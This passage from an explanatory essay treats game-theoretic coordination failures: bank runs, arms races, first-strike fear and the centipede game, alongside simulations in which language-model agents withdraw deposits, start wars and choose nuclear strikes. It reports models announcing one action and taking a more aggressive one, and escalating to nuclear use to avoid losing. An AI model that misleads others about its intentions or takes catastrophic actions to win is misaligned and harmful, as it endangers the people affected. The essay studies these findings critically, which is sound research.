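Doubt helps here because players expect a naive player to attack, and an attack succeeds only if others join it. In a bank run, depositors worry that a naive depositor will withdraw. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) analyzes a similar situation. Citizens see noisy signals of a regime's strength, and the regime falls if the share of citizens who attack is at least as large as its strength. A known share always attack, while the rest attack only if they expect to gain.

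If attacking costs 0.5 and a successful attack pays 1, regimes with a strength below 0.5 fall when no citizens are committed to attacking. When 10% of citizens are committed, the limit rises to 0.55. With very accurate signals, almost all of this increase comes from strategic citizens attacking more readily because they know about the committed ones, since the limit would barely have moved if the strategic citizens had behaved as before.

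The committed attackers need not be irrational, but the same calculation would apply to a known share of faulty agents that always attack.

### Language models in three fragile systems

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested whether LLM agents avoid such failures. Its simulation, FRAIL, has three settings, and all the agents in a run use the same model.

- **Bank run.** Fifteen depositors decide in each of up to twelve rounds whether to withdraw. A deposit pays 1 if withdrawn and 1.114 if kept to the end. The bank fails if depositors withdraw more than 8.48 of the 15 units.
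- **Debt rollover.** Eight creditors lend to one borrower, and their loans come due at different times over seven rounds. Creditors whose loans are due can demand repayment or extend. The borrower has little cash until its first assets mature in round 4.
- **Crowdfunding.** Fifteen backers can each pledge one unit, and the project needs 14. Backers get their pledges back if it doesn't launch, but lose the interest they could have earned elsewhere.

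The agents could not communicate in the baseline. Fu and colleagues then added three ways to make commitments, which the simulation enforced. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder offered to pay agents who promised not to leave, provided the venture succeeded. In the second, the same party asked for unpaid commitments, which agents could cancel with one round's notice. In the third, agents formed their own coalition, whose members could see each other's commitments and had to give notice before leaving. The table shows how often the bank or borrower failed or the project did not launch.

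| | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Participant coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Each percentage comes from 35 trials, so small differences mean little. For example, coalitions beat unpaid agreements in the bank run by a single trial. In crowdfunding, paid commitments led to the most launches, but Fu and colleagues rank them last of the three methods because the projects launched later, which cost backers interest.

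The baseline bank runs do not show that the models reasoned badly. If the bank only just fails, the remaining depositors recover about 84% of their money, so a depositor needs to be about 59% confident that the bank will survive to justify staying. Applying Morris and Shin's rule to a one-round version with no limit on withdrawals gives an expected payoff of about 0.87 from staying and almost 1 from withdrawing. In the simulation, though, the bank pays out at most 3.75 units per round and cannot fail before round 3. Depositors therefore had some time to see what the others would do, but by waiting they risked facing a queue later.

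### Early commitments and differences between models

Fu and colleagues emphasize early commitment. Trials succeeded 82% of the time when more than 45% of the group committed within three rounds, and 37% of the time when 10% or less did. The 37% figure includes trials in which no commitments were possible, but even without those, bank survival rose from 58% with the least early commitment to 91% with the most. This is a correlation, however, and models that commit quickly may also be less inclined to withdraw.

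The researchers attribute the improvement to growing confidence. Among depositors who had not committed, the average reported probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% with coalitions but rose towards 53% in the baseline. But commitments also protect the bank directly. It fails only if more than 8.48 units are withdrawn, so it is safe as long as 6.52 units stay. Coalition members locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. Once locked deposits reach 6.52 units, staying is the better choice whatever the remaining depositors do, so a depositor who knows this doesn't have to trust the others' reasoning.

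The results also varied widely between models. This table gives the number of failures in five runs.

| Model | Bank run, no commitments | Bank run, coalitions | Debt rollover, no commitments | Debt rollover, unpaid agreements | Crowdfunding, no commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
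| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A model's record in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in another. DeepSeek's bank never failed, but its borrower always failed in these conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for five of the eight baseline crowdfunding failures. With only five runs, even a perfect record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The models also used different reasoning settings, and DeepSeek ran at low effort because it often failed to finish at higher effort.

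The banks were also fragile under other financial conditions. In tests with four of the models, only 3 of 20 baseline banks survived even with more cash and better assets. When conditions were worse than in the main experiment, none survived without commitments, but 15 of 20 did with coalitions.

### Depositors who read each other's posts

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates depositors who can influence each other directly. Each depositor is a copy of GPT-4.1 mini with its own tolerance for risk. It sees the bank's condition, recent withdrawals and its neighbors' posts, then decides whether to withdraw and may post a message. The network connecting the depositors is based on Twitter activity around the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

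More connections among a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. Trouble also spread between banks, and the risk of failure rose sharply once spillover strength passed about 0.10. In a scenario modeled on 2023, depositors withdrew 40% of the deposits at a simulated First Republic, which failed, but only 6% at a safer regional bank.

The order in which the banks failed is weak evidence, because the researchers built much of it into the scenario. They scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline, gave the regional bank the lowest initial risk, and let it lose more deposits before it counted as failed. The effect of connections is more informative, because it comes from comparing networks with the bank's finances held fixed.

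About 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35% of insured ones. The insured depositors who withdrew weren't necessarily irrational, since an insured depositor may lose little by withdrawing. But other depositors would be wrong to assume that insured depositors will always keep their money in the bank.

### Speculators with no picture of each other

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, put Q-learning programs into Morris and Shin's currency-attack game. The programs start with no information about the payoffs or the other speculators, including how many there are. At first they often choose at random whether to attack, then increasingly choose the action that has earned them more on average.

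The programs tended to settle on attacking even when they had no information about the economy. In a comparable experiment that Yang cites, people who knew the payoff from attacking coordinated on a crisis only 12% of the time. When the programs received private signals of that payoff, they learned to attack if the signal exceeded a certain level. With inaccurate signals, they attacked less readily than equilibrium theory predicts but more readily than people do. When the signals were accurate, they sometimes attacked so readily that they lost money on average. They could also learn to coordinate on signals unrelated to the economy.

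Each program keeps only an average of its own past profits, which depend partly on how often the others attacked, including when they attacked at random. Yang suggests that when signals are inaccurate, the programs overestimate how likely others are to attack, but they have no separate estimate of this. A self-fulfilling crisis can therefore arise among agents that have no beliefs, and so no doubts, about each other's rationality.

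### Fear of withdrawals or doubt about rationality?

The agents in these three simulations might have feared that others would withdraw or attack, but none of the designs shows whether doubt about the others' rationality caused that fear. FRAIL's prompts gave the number of other depositors, but not what kind of agents they were, how well they reasoned, or that all the depositors ran on the same model. The bank-run prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". A depositor who left after seeing withdrawals may therefore have doubted the bank, expected the run to continue, or followed the prompt's hint. Rajan and Ruaño's depositors were also influenced by each other's posts.

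Telling FRAIL's depositors that everyone is rational would not settle the question, because rational depositors can also run. A better test would make withdrawing a clear mistake for everyone except one depositor. For example, experimenters could guarantee the others 1.1 for staying, whatever happens to the bank, and 1 for withdrawing. Rational depositors with that guarantee would stay, so the one without it would have reason to run only if it doubted that the others were rational or that they understood the guarantee.

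The experimenters could check that everyone understood the guarantee and announce the results to the group. They could then repeat the game, replacing the guaranteed depositors with programs that always leave their money in the bank. If the remaining depositor withdrew more often when playing with LLM agents than with those programs, doubt about the agents' rationality would be the likely reason. Comparing this with an ordinary bank run, where nobody has a guarantee, would show how much of the fear remains when agents don't doubt each other's rationality.

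## Escalation through fear of a first strike

A depositor that fears a bank run can protect itself by withdrawing, which harms other depositors only indirectly. When two armed sides fear each other, attacking first may be the safest move, so each may attack even though both would prefer peace.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of a first strike could escalate between two rational sides that understand their situation. In his best-known illustration, a householder goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder may expect the burglar to think this, which is a reason to shoot even sooner. Schelling called this compounding of fears a "multiplier" effect.

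If both sides know that neither gains from attacking a peaceful opponent, the situation is a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Fear can rule out peace only if something triggers that fear.

### How a small risk becomes an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two sides that decide at the same time whether to arm, when neither knows how inclined the other is to do so. Almost every type of player would like both sides to stay unarmed, but would arm if it expected the other side to. A few types prefer to arm whatever the other side does. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium. According to the paper's 2001 version, this can happen even when the chance of meeting a type that always arms is arbitrarily small.

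Suppose each side's cost of arming, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.9, and only that side knows it. Being the only unarmed side costs 1, and being the only armed side brings a gain of 0.01. One side's payoffs are then:

| | The other side stays unarmed | The other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 0 | −1 |
| Arm | 0.01 − c | −c |

A side that expects the other to arm with probability p should arm if its cost, c, is below 0.01 + 0.99p. Even if p is zero, it arms when c is below 0.01, which is true of about 1.1% of types.

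Each side can work this out about the other. If a side expects the other to arm whenever its cost is below some threshold t, then p is t/0.9. Its own threshold should therefore be 0.01 + 0.99t/0.9, or 1.1t + 0.01. Starting from 0.01, repeating this calculation gives:

| Further rounds of reasoning | Threshold | Share of types that arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.021 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.033 | 3.7% |
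| 3 | 0.046 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.185 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.640 | 71% |
| 24 | 0.9 (the maximum) | 100% |

The threshold rises by more in each round than in the last, so it never settles below 0.9. Both sides arm and neither gains an advantage, so each loses 0.45 on average, when they would have lost nothing if both had stayed unarmed.

Deeper reasoning makes the outcome worse. Two sides that stop after three rounds of reasoning each arm only about 5% of the time. Capable agents could therefore be more prone to such an arms race than people, who typically reason only one or two steps. But this would also require them to expect deep reasoning from the other side. An agent that expects the other to stop after three rounds will arm only about 7% of the time, however many rounds it could work through itself.

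The result also depends on how closely packed the costs are. If they ranged up to 1.1 instead of 0.9, each round would multiply the threshold by 0.9 instead of 1.1, and it would settle at 0.1, with about 9% of types arming. As with the slopes in the earlier formula for naive agents, the damage is limited when the multiplier is below 1 but not when it is above 1.

Talking beforehand can help prevent an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if always-arming types are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the sides first exchange messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, and an arms race almost never happens. This is surprising because a side that plans to arm also wants the other to stay unarmed, and so has a reason to send reassuring messages. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages.

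Fear of attack does not always lead to escalation. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), if losses from conflict are small and moving first is a large advantage, aggressive actions are strategic complements, meaning that each side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression. Otherwise they are strategic substitutes, and doubting the other side's rationality could make a side more cautious.

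### From a hostile type to a faulty agent

The types that always arm in this example are rational, because the burden of arming is small enough for them to gain from it. A faulty agent can have the same effect as these types. Suppose neither side gains from being the only one armed, so a rational side would not arm against an unarmed one, but each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is faulty and will arm for no reason.

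A rational side now arms if its cost of arming is below the probability that the other will arm. That probability is 0.01 + 0.99t/0.9, or 1.1t + 0.01, as before. A 1% doubt about rationality therefore makes both sides certain to arm. Without the doubt, both staying unarmed would be an equilibrium, and so would both arming.

Both sides can arm even if neither is faulty and neither doubts the other. Suppose each is certain that the other is sound, but believes that the other holds the 1% doubt and thinks it is shared. Each then expects the other to arm, so it arms too. In the guessing game, a doubt loses a third of its effect with each further level of belief, but here it keeps its full effect.

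The doubt has such a large effect only because each side's cost of arming is private. If both sides were known to have a cost of 0.45, a 1% chance of losing 1 would not justify arming, and the doubt would have to exceed 45%. When costs are private and spread out, some types are always close enough to the threshold that a slight increase in risk makes them arm.

Although the calculation is the same for hostile and faulty agents, the remedies differ. Making it more expensive to arm may deter a hostile side but have no effect on a faulty one. Testing could reveal the fault, but the result would have to be public, because a side that privately learns the other is sound may still fear that the other doubts it. Messages may also be less useful with a faulty agent, which may not choose them in its own interest.

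### Doubting motives and doubting rationality

Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated both kinds of doubt in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*. In a Hobbesian trap, fear of being attacked leads an agent to attack first. In the simulation, two civilizations in space cannot communicate. The stronger can destroy the weaker at any time, but the weaker may soon overtake it. The payoff is -1 for being destroyed and -0.1 for attacking, which represents moral reluctance to attack.

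| What the stronger side believes about the weaker | How often the stronger side attacks |
|---|---|
| It acts at random | More often the surer the stronger side is of being overtaken |
| It is rational and reluctant to attack | Never |
| It is rational, but there is a 50% chance that attacking costs it nothing | Up to 23% of the time |

A side that acts at random might attack for no reason once it is strong enough, which is a reason to destroy it early. A rational side that is reluctant to attack has no reason to do so once it has overtaken its rival, because the rival can no longer threaten it. But if its motives are uncertain, it is a possible danger too. The weaker side also tries to hide its strength 31% to 50% of the time when motives are uncertain, compared with at most 8% when both sides know each other's motives.

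The results are more mixed than the title, which suggests that higher-order reasoning makes attacks more likely. When motives were known, the attacks disappeared once agents recognized that the other side was also reasoning. Uncertainty about motives brought some of them back. The 23% figure has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points, though the attack rate did rise consistently with the perceived chance of being overtaken. Kuusela and Roy modeled only two levels of reasoning, so their simulation cannot reproduce the long build-up of fear in the arms-race example.

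An agent considering a first strike may also be watched by others it hasn't noticed. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies agents that can never be sure they know who else is present, as on an open network. In one example, an agent has located an aggressor that will attack it at every later step. Striking first raises the agent's expected survival from 1.91 to 2.63 steps out of three. But an unnoticed third agent might punish the strike, or might have helped if the first agent had held back.

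For an agent that assumes nothing about which unseen agents might exist, striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the agent puts the chance that an unseen agent acts at 44.5% or less. That limit is for two later steps, and with 200 it falls to 3.9%. These are worst-case limits, so an agent with definite beliefs about the unseen agents could still have good reason to strike when the chance is higher. Dam also makes an exception for an agent that knows every other option would destroy it.

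### Language models that can attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of four language models play a simple conflict game 320 times. Each game lasted up to ten periods. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. In the baseline, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be. In the other versions, there was a third agent, the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, or they could send public messages. This table shows the share of games that ended in war, with 20 games per model in each version.

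| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

These wars don't require fear. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each agent, from best to worst:

1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
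2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

Within a single period, attacking is therefore the best reply whether the other agent attacks or holds back, so even an agent that was certain the other was peaceful would have a reason to attack. It might hold back for the sake of later periods, but the prompt did not say how payoffs add up over time. GPT-5 wrote that attacking would get it the best outcome against a peaceful opponent and avoid the worst against an aggressive one. Swapping the two best outcomes in the payoff ranking would turn the game into a stag hunt and leave fear as the only rational reason to attack.

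The agents' written reasoning doesn't show which motive mattered more. Chupilkin classified 28% of the entries as precautionary or pre-emptive in the baseline and 34% with three agents. But agents wrote an entry in every period, and nearly all the wars began in the first. About 84% of the baseline entries therefore come from games that stayed peaceful, so the percentages are weak evidence of why agents attacked.

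Adding a third agent increases the chance of war even if no agent becomes more fearful, because there is one more agent that might attack. If each agent had attacked independently and as often as in the baseline, the war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The actual rate of 81.3% suggests that the third agent also changed how the models played. The change is clearest in Claude Sonnet, which never started a war in the baseline.

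When agents knew which period would be the last, they often reasoned backwards from it and concluded that they should attack at once. That conclusion doesn't require fear of a faulty opponent either.

Allowing messages reduced the number of wars, but almost all of the drop happened before any agent had read a message. Agents could read each other's messages only from the period after they were sent. In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, compared with 33 wars when messages were allowed. The prospect of communicating may have encouraged restraint, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made the game seem more cooperative. In either case, the comparison doesn't test Baliga and Sjöström's result, in which the sides exchange messages before they decide.

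### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested language models in a much richer setting, with 21 games between the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

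The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each had a numerical value that the models could not see, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war. All three models reached 450 or higher in most of their games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

As in Chupilkin's game, the rules rewarded aggression directly. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. The main exception was that the most extreme threats counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A model could therefore escalate to win, even if it expected no attack.

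GPT-5.2 escalated more in games with a deadline. Without one, its actions had an average value of 78, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the average rose to 200 and it won six of eight. In one of those eight games, it was behind on the final turn and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It escalated to avoid losing territory, regardless of how rational it thought its opponent was.

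### What the models expected of each other

If fear drove escalation, the more aggressive models should also predict more aggression from their opponents. The forecasts only partly support this.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points too high | 8% |

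Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression, which could help explain its own. GPT-5.2 underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, which fits its restraint in games without a deadline. But Claude's forecasts had almost no bias, and it crossed the 450 level more often than either of the others. This suggests that exaggerated fear wasn't necessary for escalation, though Claude may still have feared an opponent that really was dangerous.

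One game provides a rare direct example of a model doubting another model's reasoning. Claude often took more aggressive actions than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne interprets Claude's behavior as a deliberate strategy that GPT-5.2 mistook for incompetence. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained despite its doubt, rather than striking first, and lost the game.

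The simulation also gave one side reason for such doubts. State Alpha's briefing described the opposing leader as "erratic" and dangerously tolerant of risk, while State Beta's described its opponent as inexperienced but intelligent. Alpha seems to have taken more nuclear-level actions, but it was also the designated aggressor in every game and had the larger nuclear arsenal, so the games can't separate the effects of the briefing from those of Alpha's role and arsenal.

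Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns. Schelling called the idea of benefiting from seeming irrational "the rationality of irrationality." The strategy works best when actions are strategic substitutes, so that a frightened opponent backs down, but in these games backing down meant losing territory. Opponents de-escalated after only 4 of 28 actions at or above 450, and Gemini won 4 of its 12 games against other models.

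### Accidents and credibility

Payne's simulation included accidents that could make one side's move more aggressive than intended. They had a 5% to 15% chance at the nuclear levels, and only the affected side knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and caused both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out war. The models never told an opponent that an escalation had been accidental, even though they were prompted to consider doing so.

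Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain others' behavior by their character instead of their circumstances. But an opponent that saw Claude go further than announced would usually have been right to think it intentional, because Claude exceeded its announced intentions in 60% of its actions above 500, while an accident had at most a 15% chance of happening.

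An accident-prone opponent resembles the faulty agent in the arms-race example because it sometimes escalates without deciding to. Unlike the faulty agent, it knows when it has had an accident and could say so. But the explanation only helps if the other side believes it, and an aggressor would have a strong incentive to give the same one.

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. This would count against the idea that doubt makes crises dangerous, since sides that trusted each other's announcements should have had less to fear. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself.

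| Pair | Credibility | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High on both sides | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High on both sides | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low on both sides | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The low-credibility pair reached the nuclear level first. One of the two high-credibility pairs lasted the full 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling, the mildest nuclear option. So the claim rests mainly on the single game between two copies of Claude, and the three games also used different scenarios. Still, the games illustrate that the effect of credibility depends on what a side is expected to do. GPT-5.2's opponents often trusted it to show restraint and took advantage of that.

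In one scenario, the models were told that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of one game. In another game, Claude questioned the intelligence, opened by pulling its forces back and eventually won. The scenario raises doubt about the opponent's intentions rather than its rationality, since a perfectly rational opponent could still be planning such a strike.

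### How stable these choices are

Payne ran only 21 games across seven scenarios, so it matters whether a model would make the same choice again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios. They varied the acting state and the framing and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, all five runs produced the same recommendation for only 43% of prompts. One different choice in a long game can change the rest of the game, so a single game is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

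The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses to the crisis scenarios. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea, although the situations were otherwise identical. For three models, the rate also rose when the prompt said that the state's survival was at stake. But the same prompts suggested a nuclear strike as a possible response, and Jensen and colleagues did not test the two additions separately, so fear may not explain the increase.

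Models also launch nuclear weapons when they have nothing to fear. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final round of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time in every version, even when it was already winning. In Payne's games, the same model never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Willingness to launch in a simulation is therefore not by itself evidence of fear, and it can vary greatly with the setting.

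For some models, even the language of the prompt changed how often they launched. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was winning, the rates were 40% and 0%. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, while five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When its side was already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the original launch rate of 40%, although the opponent and the payoffs were unchanged.

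## Whether certainty about each other's rationality would make agents safer

Removing AI agents' doubts about each other's rationality would not always make them safer. In the arms-race example, a 1% doubt was enough to make both sides arm, and removing it would at least make peace an equilibrium again. But in some other games, players who are certain of each other's rationality do badly, and a slight doubt leaves everyone better off.

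### Certainty in the centipede game

The best-known case is the centipede game, which Alan ended at once because he expected Fiona to stop later. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had pairs of students play a four-move version for money. On each turn, a player could end the game by taking the larger of two sums and leaving the smaller to the other player. Passing doubled both sums and gave the other player the choice.

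| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction solves such a game from the end. At move 4, the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so a rational player takes. A first player who knows this takes $1.60 at move 3, because passing would bring only $0.80. The second player foresees that and takes $0.80 at move 2, so the first player takes $0.40 at move 1. The players get $0.50 in total, when they could have had $8 by passing at every move.

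As in Alan and Fiona's game, each step back requires another level of belief, and common knowledge of rationality provides enough levels for a game of any length. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that such common knowledge leads to the backward-induction outcome in every finite game where players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and never face ties between payoffs. In the centipede game, the first player therefore ends the game at once. Chupilkin's language models acted much like this when they knew which period would be the last, and all their games ended in war.

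The conclusion fails if the first player is only fairly sure that the second is rational. If the second player passes at move 2 with probability p, a first player who passes once and then takes expects 1.60p + 0.20(1 − p) dollars. This is more than the $0.40 from taking immediately whenever p exceeds 1/7. The same threshold applies at moves 2 and 3.

In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment with students, only 7% of the four-move games ended at move 1, and second players passed 62% of the time at move 2. A first player who passed once and then took would have earned about $1.07 on average. Following Aumann's theorem and taking at move 1 would have earned much less. Aumann regarded common knowledge of rationality as an ideal that real players rarely meet.

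The philosopher Robert Stalnaker and others objected to the theorem itself. Aumann assumes that players would choose rationally even at moves that rational players never reach, and that everyone keeps believing this whatever happens. But if the second player gets to move, they have just seen the first player do something the theory rules out. If they take this as a sign that the first player may well pass again, their best reply is to pass, and a first player who foresees that has a reason to pass at the start. Even agents that start out completely certain of each other's rationality may therefore lose that certainty after one odd action.

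### How a slight doubt supports cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 5. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the two repeat the game for a known number of rounds and their rationality is common knowledge, they will defect in every round, by backward induction.

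In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) added a small doubt to the game by letting one player think the other might be following tit for tat, a rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. If the other player is rational, it has a reason to imitate the rule, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is rational, and both would then defect until the end. The doubting player also has a reason to cooperate, since a defection would provoke one in return. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length.

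The arithmetic is easier with a slightly different rule, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Suppose a player thinks there is a 5% chance that its opponent follows this rule, and n rounds remain. Defecting now earns the player at most 5, because neither side will cooperate afterwards. Cooperating until the opponent defects earns at least 0.05 × 3n − 0.95 × 5 on average, even if every rational opponent would defect immediately. This is more than 5 when n exceeds 65, so the player cooperates while more than 65 rounds remain. A rational opponent who foresees this cooperates until about the same point. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they both cooperate in more than 900.

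In the centipede game, the doubt can be much smaller. Suppose the first player believes with probability q that the second always passes. A rational second player can benefit from being mistaken for an always-passer. In equilibrium, it passes at move 2 just often enough that, after a pass, the first player puts the chance of an always-passer at 1/7 and is indifferent about passing again. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a pass at move 2 must then be 7q. The first player should pass at move 1 if 7q exceeds 1/7, so q must exceed 1/49, or about 2%.

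Every two extra moves divide this threshold by seven. A doubt of 0.3% is enough with six moves, and a doubt of one in 280 million is enough with twenty. The players also gain from the doubt when it is mistaken. In the four-move game with a q of 5%, two rational players average about 61 and 80 cents, compared with 40 and 10 if their rationality were common knowledge. McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results with a similar model, in which about one player in twenty is an altruist who always passes.

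Whether doubt makes agents safer depends on what they suspect each other of. Rational agents arm if they suspect that another agent is faulty and might arm for no reason, but they cooperate if they suspect that it is faulty in a way that might lead it to return cooperation. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) showed that, with a suitable choice of suspected irrational behavior, almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium of a long enough game. So it isn't possible to say in general whether a little doubt helps.

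Cooperation between agents can also be bad for others. Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their customers would prefer them to defect by cutting prices.

### Do expert reasoners stop at once?

If certainty about each other's rationality leads players to end the centipede game, pairs of players known for looking many moves ahead should end it sooner. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, tested a six-move version at chess tournaments. The first player stopped immediately in 69% of games, and every grandmaster who moved first did so. They then brought chess players and students into the laboratory and told them whether their opponent was a chess player or a student.

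| First player | Second player | Games that ended at move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 3% |
| Student | Chess player | 30% |
| Chess player | Student | 37.5% |
| Chess player | Chess player | 72.5% |

For both students and chess players, facing a chess player raised the first player's rate of stopping by roughly 30 percentage points. This is good evidence that beliefs about the opponent mattered, because the first players in each group had the same ability on average against either type of opponent. Games between chess players, who had the most reason to trust each other's reasoning, left the most money unclaimed.

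Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, found nearly the opposite with other tournament players. Fewer than 4% of their centipede games ended at move 1. They also had the players race to 100. In this game, two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 9, or from 1 to 10 in another version, to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. In the 1 to 9 version, a player who brings the total to 90, 80, 70 or any lower multiple of 10 can always win. The winning strategy works whatever the opponent thinks or does, so the race tests backward induction without testing trust.

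Many of the chess players solved the race, but their performance in it was unrelated to how they played the centipede game. Passing was evidently not caused by a failure to reason backwards. The players who passed may have correctly judged that most of the others would pass too.

It is unclear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Expertise alone doesn't seem to create common knowledge of rationality, and it probably doesn't among AI agents either. Two highly capable models could each work out the backward-induction answer and still differ on whether the other would act on it.

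### Agents that can read each other's code

Software has an option that chess players lack. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who each submit a program to choose for them. Every program can read the text of the others before it acts. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players submit this program:

1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
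3. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Tennenholtz proved that programs can make any outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee against hostile opponents.

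Certainty about rationality would not have produced this cooperation, because two ordinary players who are certain of each other's rationality both defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The programs cooperate because each can see that the other's cooperation is conditional on its own. The commitments in FRAIL's bank runs worked similarly, by making some depositors' future actions known.

An exact comparison is also fragile, since an extra space in one program can turn cooperation into defection. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them differently. The chance of cooperating outright keeps the simulations from nesting forever. If that chance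 is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

For any of this to work, each agent must have access to the other's program, be able to work out what the program will do, and know that the program it has read is the one that will run.

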